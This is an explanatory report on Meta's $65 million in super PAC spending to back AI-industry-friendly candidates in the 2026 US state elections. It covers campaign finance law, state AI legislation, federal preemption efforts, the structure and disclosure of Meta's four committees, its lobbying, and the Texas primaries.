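# Meta's $65 million for AI-friendly candidates in the 2026 US state elections

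## Super PACs, state AI laws and how they met in the 2026 elections

Meta set aside $65 million to help elect state politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence industry in the 2026 US elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites this figure from New York Times reporting and lists it alongside the rest of the industry's political spending. Meta planned to spend the money through four committees, beginning in Texas and Illinois, but got $25 million back before the November vote.

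Two developments led to the effort. Since 2010, courts have let companies spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. And for about three years, state legislatures have written far more of the country's AI law than Congress has.

### Gifts to candidates and outside spending

American law treats money given to a politician very differently from money spent on that politician's behalf. Federal law bars companies from giving treasury money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. State laws vary, and states that allow company contributions usually cap them. In California, for example, a company could give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election in the 2025–26 cycle.

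A company that wants to spend a thousand times as much has to do it outside the campaign, through an independent expenditure. This is spending on, say, a television advertisement or a mailing that openly urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate. *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, explains that the spender may not act "in concert or cooperation with" the candidate, the campaign or a party, nor at their request or suggestion. A committee may still share a candidate's aims, and it is free to read the candidate's website and take up the same themes.

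Two rulings in 2010 removed the ceiling on such spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government may not stop corporations and unions from paying for independent expenditures. The majority reasoned that only corruption or its appearance can justify limits on political money, and that spending not coordinated with a politician involves no exchange of favours. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* to contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* summarises the ruling as finding limits on those contributions unconstitutional.

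The two rulings led to the super PAC (PAC is short for political action committee). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money from companies and individuals, but it may not give to candidates or parties. It must name its donors to the FEC, though the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that this does not always reveal the original source of the money, since a donor may be another group with its own donors. Strictly speaking, the term applies only to federal elections. Journalists also use it for similar committees that work only in state races, which is reasonable because the same constitutional reasoning binds the states. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2012, when it struck down a Montana ban on corporate political spending.

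### Why federal trackers miss state committees

The FEC oversees elections for president, Senate and House, so a committee that spends only on races for governor or the state legislature does not file with it. Such a committee is usually a 527 organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts political groups, and it reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Those reports list donors who gave $200 or more in a year and payees who received $500 or more. The payee is often an advertising firm, and the committee does not have to say on the form which candidate the advertisement was about. Some groups that already disclose in detail to a state need not send the IRS these reports. Finding out what a committee spent on a particular race therefore requires checking the state's own records, which each state keeps differently.

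Texas bars companies from giving to candidates, but since a 2013 appeals court ruling they have been able to give unlimited amounts to committees that only spend independently of candidates. These committees report to the Texas Ethics Commission. Illinois lets companies give candidates limited amounts, but the limits lapse for every candidate in a legislative race once independent spending in that race passes $100,000. Committees there file with the State Board of Elections. California limits contributions to candidates but not independent spending. In the last 90 days before an election, committees must report any independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours.

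Jenkins reported two counts of AI-related political money from August 2026. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, found that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal races. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, counted more than $20 million in state races, most of it from Meta and Google. The two groups work separately, so adding their figures gives only a rough total. A reader who saw only the federal figure would have thought Meta was not involved. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* correctly described the company's national committee as "nonfederal" when it launched in 2025.

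By August, the Tech Oversight Project had collected more than 175 of the advertisements for federal and state candidates. Researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue.

### Primaries, runoffs and open seats

Much of this money arrived months before the general election on 3 November. Many legislative districts lean so far towards one party that the seat is effectively decided in that party's primary, the earlier vote in which its supporters choose a nominee. In Texas, which voted on 3 March, a candidate needs more than half the vote to win a primary, and if nobody gets it, the top two go to a runoff. Illinois, which voted on 17 March, has no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes becomes the nominee. California held a top-two primary on 2 June, in which all candidates for state office appeared on one ballot and the two with the most votes advanced to November,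 even if they belonged to the same party. An open seat, where the current holder is not running, tends to draw several little-known candidates, and a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can make one of them familiar to voters.

### What the statehouses have been passing

Congress has passed little on AI, which has suited the companies' lobbyists, but state legislatures have been more active. When Meta announced its national committee, its spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that state politicians had introduced 1,100 technology proposals in 2025 alone. That figure comes from an interested party and covers technology policy in general, not just AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) gives a comparison for 2026 but no total. It reports that in June, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members come from industry, universities and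 civic groups, said that legislators, including Republicans, had already introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Most bills die, so these counts are better evidence of legislators' interest than of the burden on companies, which depends on the bills that pass.

California has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The best known is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons or a large-scale hack. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

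New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, likewise requires the largest developers to write safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026 with SB 315, under which an independent auditor would review whether a developer complies with its own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, and was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June.

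Colorado, by contrast, scaled back its AI Act of 2024, the broadest of the state laws, which was aimed at discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires telling people when such a system is in use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News reported that state legislators more widely had given up on sweeping bills, which governors tended to veto, and returned with narrower ones.

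Narrower laws can still harm a company like Meta. SB 53 and similar laws require plans, reports and audits, and they apply to only a handful of developers. But a growing number of states, Republican and Democratic, have restricted how chatbots may talk to children. Those restrictions govern the product itself, and Meta has put a chatbot into apps that teenagers use every day.

States also have power over the data centres that run AI, which need a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. State regulators set the rates that determine how much of the cost of new power lines and plants falls on households, and legislatures decide whether to give data centres tax breaks. Disputes over data centres do not follow party lines. In Florida, Byron Donalds, the Republican frontrunner for governor, announced federal legislation to regulate them, as Jenkins noted. A letter of 19 November 2026 from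 the office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, listed families' energy bills and farmers' water near the top of the public's worries about AI. Congress was under pressure too. In September, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

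### The push for a federal override

Congress could override many of these laws with a single statute, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Technology companies have wanted it for AI because they would then deal with one slow-moving legislature instead of many, but they have so far failed to get it.

Congress first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, through a large budget bill. The proposal began as a ten-year moratorium and shrank to a five-year pause before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. President Trump then urged Congress to revive it, and supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. That effort faltered on 2 December 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it,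 according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Nine days later Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, a point that Alan Butler, EPIC's director, has pressed ever since. Congress had also rejected preemption twice by February 2026, when news of Meta's $65 million broke, so a company worried about state AI laws still had good reason to care who held state office.

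The administration kept trying to override state AI laws through the spring and summer. In March the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority. It is unclear whether the administration acted on its threat to sue over state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast refers to a Justice Department suit over Colorado's original law, which the state replaced before any court had ruled, but ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law.

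The main effort in the House was an early June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

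Much of the argument since then has been about whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from asking more of a company than Congress does, or a floor, which lets them ask more but not less. The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, set a ceiling over a small area. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, submit to independent audits and report incidents. In return, it would bar states from adding obligations on those three subjects, according to Broadband Breakfast. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, presented the July version as a cure for the "patchwork of state regulations", but that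 version would have left states much of their power over chatbots and children.

No such bill became law before the election. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changes the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum. It would leave more protective state laws in place and override weaker ones. Meanwhile, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly in the new Congress.

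Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. That seems right, since a federal floor would leave in place the strictest state laws, which are the ones the industry most wants removed. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws, and neither the attorney general's task force nor the Federal Trade Commission's theory had led to a court ruling against one.

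## The four committees and how the $65 million was divided

On 18 February 2026, two weeks before the Texas primary, Schleifer and Zdun reported in the New York Times that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, beginning in Texas and Illinois. They wrote that a new committee called Forge the Future Project would back Republicans and another, Making Our Tomorrow, would back Democrats. Meta had launched two other committees in 2025, bringing the total to four.

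Mui had already reported for Politico on 2 February, in *Meta gives $65M to two super PACs to elect California state candidates*, that Meta had put $65 million into the two older committees. Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, its national committee, and $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California, its committee for its home state. The Times reported that the two party committees would draw on the national committee's $45 million, so they added nothing to the total, and both stories describe the same $65 million.

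Meta set aside $20 million for California, a little less than a third of the total, but some of the coverage was misleading about this too. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates*, which carries the opening of the Politico report, describes the whole sum as meant for candidates in California. Harikrishnan (2026), in *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California's Tech Policy*, retold the Politico report under a similar headline.

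| Committee | Began | Backs | First active in | Led by | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | August 2025 | Both parties | California | Brian Rice, a Meta vice president | $20 million from Meta |
| American Technology Excellence Project | September 2025 | Both parties | Texas and Illinois, through the two party committees | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions | $45 million from Meta |
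| Forge the Future Project | November 2025 | Republicans | Texas | Brian Baker | $2.75 million by the end of March 2026, out of the $45 million |
| Making Our Tomorrow | November 2025 | Democrats | Illinois | Hilltop Public Solutions | $2.75 million by the end of March 2026, out of the $45 million |

### A budget, mostly unspent

The $65 million, which news stories said Meta had "committed" or "pledged", was an opening budget. Meta had moved all of it to the two older committees by the end of 2025, but they had spent only about 1%. According to Harikrishnan, the national committee had spent just over $329,000 on polling, consultants and lawyers. META California still had about $19.7 million of its $20 million.

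Meta said in February that it might give either committee more later in the year. Instead, the two committees returned $25 million to the company in July and August, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which drew on a later Times story. That left at most $40 million of the original $65 million for elections.

### META California

META California came first. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, wrote that Meta "quietly filed" to create it, and that it became public in late August 2025, on the same day as Leading the Future, another super PAC for the AI industry. Leading the Future was a national network that expected more than $100 million from several large donors. Nguyen considered Meta's committee the more unusual of the two because super PACs normally pool money from donors who share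 an interest, whereas this one was backed by a single company and worked in a single state.

Published accounts differ on whether Meta transferred the $20 million in July or August. If it was July, the committee had the money before the public knew the committee existed.

The committee would support candidates of either party who favoured AI and opposed strict regulation. A Meta spokesperson said that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation, block AI progress" and make California lose its lead in technology, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. As of February 2026, the committee had not ruled out entering the race for governor.

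Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, leads the committee. A company officer may run such a committee because its spending must be independent of candidates but need not be independent of the donor.

California is also the only state where Meta used a single committee for both parties from the start. A plausible reason is that the state's top-two primary puts both parties' candidates on one ballot, so a committee has less need to present itself as Republican or Democratic.

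### The national committee

Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project on 23 September 2025, about a month after META California. The committee hired Brian Baker, a longtime Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to lead it. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland told Axios that the company was investing "tens of millions" but could not yet name the first states or say how many people the committee would employ. Meta transferred the $45 million that month. The exact figure became public more than four months later, when Politico obtained the committee's tax filings.

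Holland gave the committee three aims: to promote and defend American technology companies, to argue for progress in AI, and to put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third aim matches a law that Meta calls for on its page about its political activities. The law would make app stores verify a user's age and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so much of the work of checking ages would fall to them rather than to Meta.

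Rice described the candidates Meta had in mind as people who "embrace AI development" and champion the American technology industry. This description does not commit a candidate to a position on any particular bill, so a politician who wanted stricter rules for chatbots could still claim to fit it.

### The two party committees

The party committees' records begin two months later. In ProPublica's database of IRS filings, *Forge the Future Project*, the page for the Republican committee, shows a first reporting period starting on 20 November 2025. *Making Our Tomorrow*, the page for the Democratic committee, gives 18 November. Meta's consultants probably set the committees up on or near those dates. Neither committee raised or spent anything before the new year.

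Both filings give the committee's purpose as "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates." They do not mention AI, technology or a party. Meta's own description refers only to state candidates, but the wording in the filings would also allow the committees to work in city and county elections. Local officials often decide whether a company may build a data centre.

Baker and Hilltop, the two partners in the national committee, each run a committee for their own party. Baker leads the Republican one, whose treasurer is Khaki Brownlow. Hilltop runs the Democratic one, with Peter Kauffman as spokesman and Nhi Pham as treasurer.

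A donor supporting candidates from both parties might want a separate committee for each, largely because of primaries. The voters who choose a Republican nominee in Texas are mostly committed Republicans, and a rival could easily embarrass a candidate whose supporters were also paying to elect Democrats in Illinois. With separate committees, advertisements can appeal to conservatives in one state and liberals in another without naming the same sponsor. American campaign firms also tend to work for only one party, with their own pollsters, voter lists and contacts. Meta also had a reason to work with both parties. Republicans run the state government in Texas and Democrats run it in Illinois, so a company that befriended only one party would have little influence in many of the states that matter to it.

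Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had already used this design in the 2024 congressional elections, with one affiliate for Republicans and another for Democrats.

Meta gave its two arms, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, $2.75 million each in the first three months of 2026. The combined $5.5 million is about an eighth of the national committee's $45 million. Forge the Future spent $1.36 million in that period, and Making Our Tomorrow spent about half as much, $694,332. The equal funding suggests that Meta wanted to treat the parties alike, while the spending depended on which races its consultants thought were worth entering.

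Meta's representatives told the Times that the committees would mostly support incumbents and candidates for open seats. This is a cautious strategy because incumbents usually win, so a committee that backs them will probably have helped someone who will vote on AI bills. In an open seat, the spending doesn't offend a sitting legislator, and the winner may stay for years. Trying to unseat a legislator who has written laws the company dislikes is riskier, because if the attempt fails, the company has made an enemy who still holds office. But the cautious approach also makes success hard to measure, since many of the incumbents would have won without help.

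### Where the party committees' money came from

The Republican committee's report to the state does not quite fit the Times' account of the funding. Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, examined the report and found that it lists $1.365 million received in February from Meta itself, not from the American Technology Excellence Project.

The Texas report probably names the original source of money that had passed through the national committee. If Meta instead paid the party committees directly, on top of the $45 million, it had put as much as $70.5 million into its four committees by the end of March. That seems unlikely, because Anastasakos relates that in October the Times was still dividing a total of $65 million into $45 million and $20 million.

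The $1.365 million is also about half of what Forge the Future told the IRS it had received. Both reports could be correct, because the Texas figure covers only February, while the IRS figure covers the whole quarter and every state.

### How easily voters could see Meta's role

How much voters could learn about Meta's role depended on the state. In Texas, the Republican committee registered as "Forge the Future Project with Meta". California requires a sponsored committee to include the sponsor's name in its own name. META California does this in an unusual way, through the initials of "Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across". The state also requires a committee's advertisements to list its largest donors.

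The names Making Our Tomorrow and American Technology Excellence Project do not suggest a link to Meta. An Illinois voter who received a mailing from the Democratic committee would have had to read news coverage or look up official records to learn who had paid for it. Both party committees' IRS filings list Meta Platforms, Inc. as a related organisation.

However, the IRS records were of little use during the primaries. A search in January or February would have shown two committees that had raised and spent nothing. The first report to show any money covers the period to 31 March, two weeks after Illinois voted and four weeks after Texas. Before those primaries, people could learn about the spending only from state filings and the press.

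The $45 million gift, the largest in the whole effort, was even harder to find. It did not appear at first in the IRS's online database. Meta blamed technical problems and said that paper filings were on their way. Researchers and journalists often search these records through ProPublica's database, which covers only electronic filings, so a paper report of the gift would not have appeared there.

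Meta was also slow to update its own website. On a copy of its US page from May 2026, Meta said that it "plans to support" state candidates through "two newly formed" organisations, META California and the national committee. By then the other two had spent about $2 million between them. A version of the page for readers outside the United States listed all four by August. Meta also publishes a list of its corporate political contributions, but updates it only twice a year.

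According to the page, Meta's head of global policy oversees all of the company's political activity, with help from its policy, communications and legal staff. A committee of independent directors oversees the policy on political contributions. Meta also says that its executives' personal politics do not influence its giving and that it makes no campaign contribution expecting something in return. Outsiders cannot check the first claim. The second is narrower than it sounds, because a company can hope for friendlier laws without a promise from any particular politician.

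### Political money outside the $65 million

The $65 million excludes another $5 million that Meta gave to California Leads, a separate committee it funded together with Google. Harikrishnan mentions a new committee with $10 million from the two companies, which fits an equal split. With that $5 million included, Meta had set aside $70 million for state elections by early February 2026, including $25 million for California alone.

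Meta also has a conventional political action committee, which it formed in 2011 as Facebook, Inc. PAC. The committee gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates for Congress, within federal limits, and reports to the FEC monthly. Meta may also give company money directly to candidates for state office where state law allows.

The largest of these other sums was the $50 million Meta contributed to Governor Newsom's plan to redevelop three state-owned buildings near the Capitol in Sacramento. The contribution was unrelated to any election campaign, but it was more than Meta gave its national election committee, and Newsom decides whether to sign California's technology bills.

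## Meta's move from small donations to its largest election budget

Before 2025, Meta spent heavily on lobbying but gave little to candidates. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg made the biggest political gift linked to the company, a set of grants from his personal fortune to election offices rather than campaigns.

### Small gifts from employees and executives

Meta's employee-funded PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, which draws on federal records. Republicans received 52% of the money and Democrats 46%. The median Democrat received $3,000 over those years and the median Republican $2,500, and no member received more than $15,000. A PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, so Meta's gifts were usually well under the limit.

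The PAC used to spend more. ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. PAC* lists $484,754 of spending for 2014, and its *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac* lists $172,208 for 2024. Both totals may cover only the final year of a two-year election cycle. The PAC's treasurer in 2014 was Joel Kaplan, who now runs Meta's global policy.

Employees have also given their own money. In the 2016 presidential race they gave $1.1 million to help Hillary Clinton's campaign and $5,171 to Donald Trump's, according to the New Statesman (2025). Executives' recent gifts are more evenly split between the parties. Citation Needed, Molly White's publication, lists $5,000 from Zuckerberg to the company PAC in January 2026, the most an individual may give a PAC in a year. Kaplan has given mainly to Republicans, including $5,000 to Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Brian Rice, who leads META California, gave $10,000 to the House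 Democrats' campaign committee in June 2026.

### The 2020 election grants

In 2020, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave about $400 million to two nonprofits that helped election officials run the presidential election during the pandemic. Most of it went through the Center for Tech and Civic Life to local election offices, which spent it on things like temporary staff, protective equipment and machines for handling postal ballots.

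Many Republicans believed that Zuckerberg's grants to election offices had favoured Democratic cities and raised turnout there. They called the money "Zuckerbucks", and more than two dozen states have since banned or restricted private funding of election offices. According to the New Statesman, Trump threatened in a picture book caption to imprison Zuckerberg if he unlawfully influenced the 2024 election. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg said he would not repeat the grants and wanted to be neutral.

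A month later, The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Done With Politics* described Zuckerberg as cynical after years of bad experiences in Washington. He and other Meta leaders believed that both parties loathed technology and taking up political causes would only bring the company more scrutiny. He had complained to people at a conference that summer about the blowback to Meta from his philanthropy.

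Eleven months after that article, Meta had its own super PAC. Zuckerberg had become disillusioned with causes such as immigration and social justice, which had nothing to do with Meta's business and annoyed one party or the other. The new committees served a commercial purpose and backed both parties, so the change was less abrupt than it looks.

### Closer ties with Republicans

Brian Baker leads Meta's Republican committee. Zuckerberg hired him before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to Quartz. Business Insider reported that his job also included winning over right-wing media and political operatives, many of whom thought Meta was biased against conservatives.

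InfluenceWatch reports that after Trump won, Zuckerberg dined with him at Mar-a-Lago and Meta gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Meta had historically avoided such donations, according to The New York Sun's *Meta, in Latest Republican-Friendly Hire, Brings on Former Trump Campaign Staffer*.

Meta also changed its leadership. Kaplan, a Republican, replaced the former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg as head of global policy in early 2025. Semafor called the company's political operation "well placed for a Republican-dominated Washington". In January 2026 Zuckerberg named Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump official, as Meta's president and vice chair. Her work would include partnering with governments to promote Meta's AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dina Powell McCormick, former Trump official and Dave McCormick’s wife* (2026).

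Despite Meta's better relations with the White House, the Federal Trade Commission said in January 2026 that it would appeal the company's win in a long-running monopoly case. But the administration largely agreed with Meta on AI, which left the states as the main source of new rules.

### The $65 million beside Meta's lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures cited in DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. By then it had roughly one lobbyist for every six members of Congress, as Axios reported in *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The lobbyists worked on issues including children's online safety, AI regulation and AI chip exports.

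Meta's lobbying continued at about the same rate in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported $7.1 million for the first quarter, and Issue One, a political reform group, reported nearly $6 million for the second. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million for the third. The nine-month total was about $19 million, slightly below the $19.7 million Issue One counted for the same months of 2025. Meta's election spending was in addition to its lobbying.

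The $65 million was about two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in a record year, and nearly a hundred times what the PAC had given current members of Congress since 2021. It was still much less than Zuckerberg and Chan's grants, and small compared with Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS, or about $65 million every three hours.

### Data centres and state bills

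Meta's stake in AI has grown much faster than its political budget. Its capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and their computers, was a little over $70 billion in 2025. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company forecast between $135 billion and $145 billion for 2026. At that rate, $65 million covers about four hours of capital spending. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was negative in the third quarter of 2026.

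A company investing on that scale needs places to build, affordable electricity and products it can sell in every state. State governments have some power over all three, and they were using it more often. In 2025, 38 states had adopted AI laws by September, according to Quartz, which cited the National Conference of State Legislatures. Meta preferred to cite the number of bills introduced, 1,100. CIO Dive described those bills as AI-related, but some may not have been.

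Bills also pass much more easily in statehouses than in Congress, as Axios pointed out, so it is more useful to have friendly legislators there before a vote.

### The example of Fairshake

The cryptocurrency industry had recently shown that a single industry could fund a large super PAC campaign. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each major party, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Most of their money came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

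Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost in the Senate primary. An affiliate then spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee and a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. The advertisements covered whatever was likely to move voters in each race and rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

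This kind of spending can affect politicians it never targets. A member of Congress who saw Brown lose had a reason to avoid a fight with the crypto industry, particularly since Fairshake soon announced it had more than $100 million ready for 2026. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry had wanted on digital coins pegged to the dollar. Many Democrats had voted for it. Meta's first super PAC became public that August.

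Fairshake is probably less powerful than its record suggests. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points, which might have been enough to defeat Brown anyway, and he supported the GENIUS Act himself. Many of the candidates Fairshake backed were likely to win without it. But companies deciding whether to copy Fairshake could see that its campaign was cheap and apparently successful. Issue One described these companies' election spending as "a playbook taken directly from the crypto industry's success".

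Meta adopted only part of Fairshake's method. It preferred to support incumbents and candidates for open seats, which left little room for attacks on sitting politicians. Those attacks were the part of Fairshake's campaign most likely to frighten other politicians.

### Meta's case for a national standard

When Meta launched the national committee, Rice warned of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations that threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI". Baker said the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". Rachel Holland, Meta's spokesperson, said poorly written state bills could hurt the United States in the AI race with China.

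The argument about cost is serious. A company usually offers the same AI model across the country. If states define a chatbot differently, or set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, the company must either maintain several versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, legislators in one large state in effect write the law for people in other states, who cannot vote for them. Small companies may suffer most, because complying with 50 sets of rules costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs Meta, and the start-up has far less revenue.

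Congress should therefore write the rules, as it does for other products that cross state lines. Competition with China makes this more urgent. If American developers spend months adapting products to state laws while Chinese developers deal with a single national government, the Americans could lose users and investment that would be hard to win back.

### Congress has left a gap

Congress has not written the rules, which weakens this argument. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* noted in early 2026 that no national law explicitly regulated AI. There are narrow exceptions, such as a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But a state that gave up its own AI laws in 2025 would have been left with almost none. Meta's lobbyists were also among those working to keep federal rules light.

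A company that wanted only uniform AI rules could propose a strict national law or ask states to copy a common model. On its political activities page, Meta calls for "smart regulation" of AI but does not describe a federal AI law that it would accept. The state legislators its committees support cannot pass a national standard. They can reduce the patchwork of state laws only by copying other states or passing fewer laws.

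The claim about investment also looks weak. Meta nearly doubled its capital spending in the year after 38 states adopted AI laws. It might have spent even more without them, and its spending doesn't show how the laws affected smaller companies, but they evidently did not stop the largest investors from building. Many state bills also have little to do with competition with China, since a rule on how a chatbot may talk to a 13-year-old in Utah hardly affects which country develops the most capable model.

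Meta has a stronger argument when it says that some state laws are badly written. Colorado's legislators replaced their own AI Act before it had been fully tested, which suggests that they agreed with some of the criticism. That supports writing state laws more carefully, but it does little to justify waiting for Congress, which has repeatedly failed to act.

### Parental control and the app stores

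On children's safety, by contrast, Meta asks for a specific law requiring app stores to check users' ages, which matches its national committee's third aim, parental control. There is a reasonable case for doing this in the store. A parent could approve all of a teenager's apps in one place instead of dealing with dozens of companies, and fewer of those companies would need to collect identity documents. Senator Mike Lee's office, which promotes a federal version called the App Store Accountability Act, cites a letter of support from more than 100 child advocacy organisations and a poll in which 88% of parents wanted stores to require their approval. The poll came from the Digital Childhood Alliance, which an opinion article in Deseret News (2025) accused Meta of quietly supporting.

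Critics think the real purpose is to move responsibility away from Meta. The Deseret News article argued that such a law makes Apple handle the paperwork for the harm Meta's products cause. The App Association's *ACT Submission for SJC Online Safety Hearing* warned that receiving users' ages from the stores would expose other developers to significant legal risks. Federal privacy law already requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child it knows to be under 13, and a developer who has received the child's age can no longer claim not to know it.

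Besides saving the cost of checking ages, Meta would receive more reliable ages than its users now supply. An app-store law does not regulate what a teenager sees after a parent has approved Instagram, but legislators who had passed one could tell parents that they had acted. That might ease the pressure for laws on what Meta controls, such as its recommendation feeds, notifications and chatbots.

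The state versions also form a patchwork. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reported in June that Alabama's law would take effect in January 2027, most of Utah's in May and Louisiana's in July. Utah's and Alabama's laws cover existing accounts as well as new ones. Utah also removed the state's power to enforce its law and left enforcement to private lawsuits. Meta prefers a single national rule here too, and the federal bill appeared in six of its quarterly lobbying reports between January 2025 and September 2026, according to contributions.fyi. But it has supported this kind of state law, whose costs fall mostly on other companies, while warning that state AI laws threaten innovation.

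The states then forced Meta to do some of the age checking itself. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia over claims that its apps harmed children. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, more than 270 times the election budget. Under-18s in the participating jurisdictions get a default two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am. Meta must also adopt an outside age-checking system within a year, according to MLex's *Meta agrees to implement age assurance within a year* (2026).

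*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to evidence emerging at trial and bills then pending in California. Meta denied the allegations. The settlement also gives Meta a reason to want the same limits on its competitors, because about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying matching sums.

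Meta said in the same announcement that it would keep pushing for app-store laws. These laws would still save it money and trouble, because age checks by Apple and Google would help it meet its new obligations. But they would not end its legal exposure over children. In October, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that several more youth-related trials were due in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

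## Texas: money for Republicans in the March 2026 primaries

The Texas legislature meets every other year, so the legislators elected in 2026 will decide its policy on AI and data centres in 2027. Meta started its campaign in Texas. Shortly before the primary on 3 March, Forge the Future, its Republican committee, spent more than $1.2 million on 12 candidates. Eleven won, but about 40% of the money went to the one who lost.

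### What Meta had at stake

Meta has data centre projects in Fort Worth, Temple and El Paso, Texas. *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost of the El Paso project at $10 billion, more than 150 times Meta's whole election budget.

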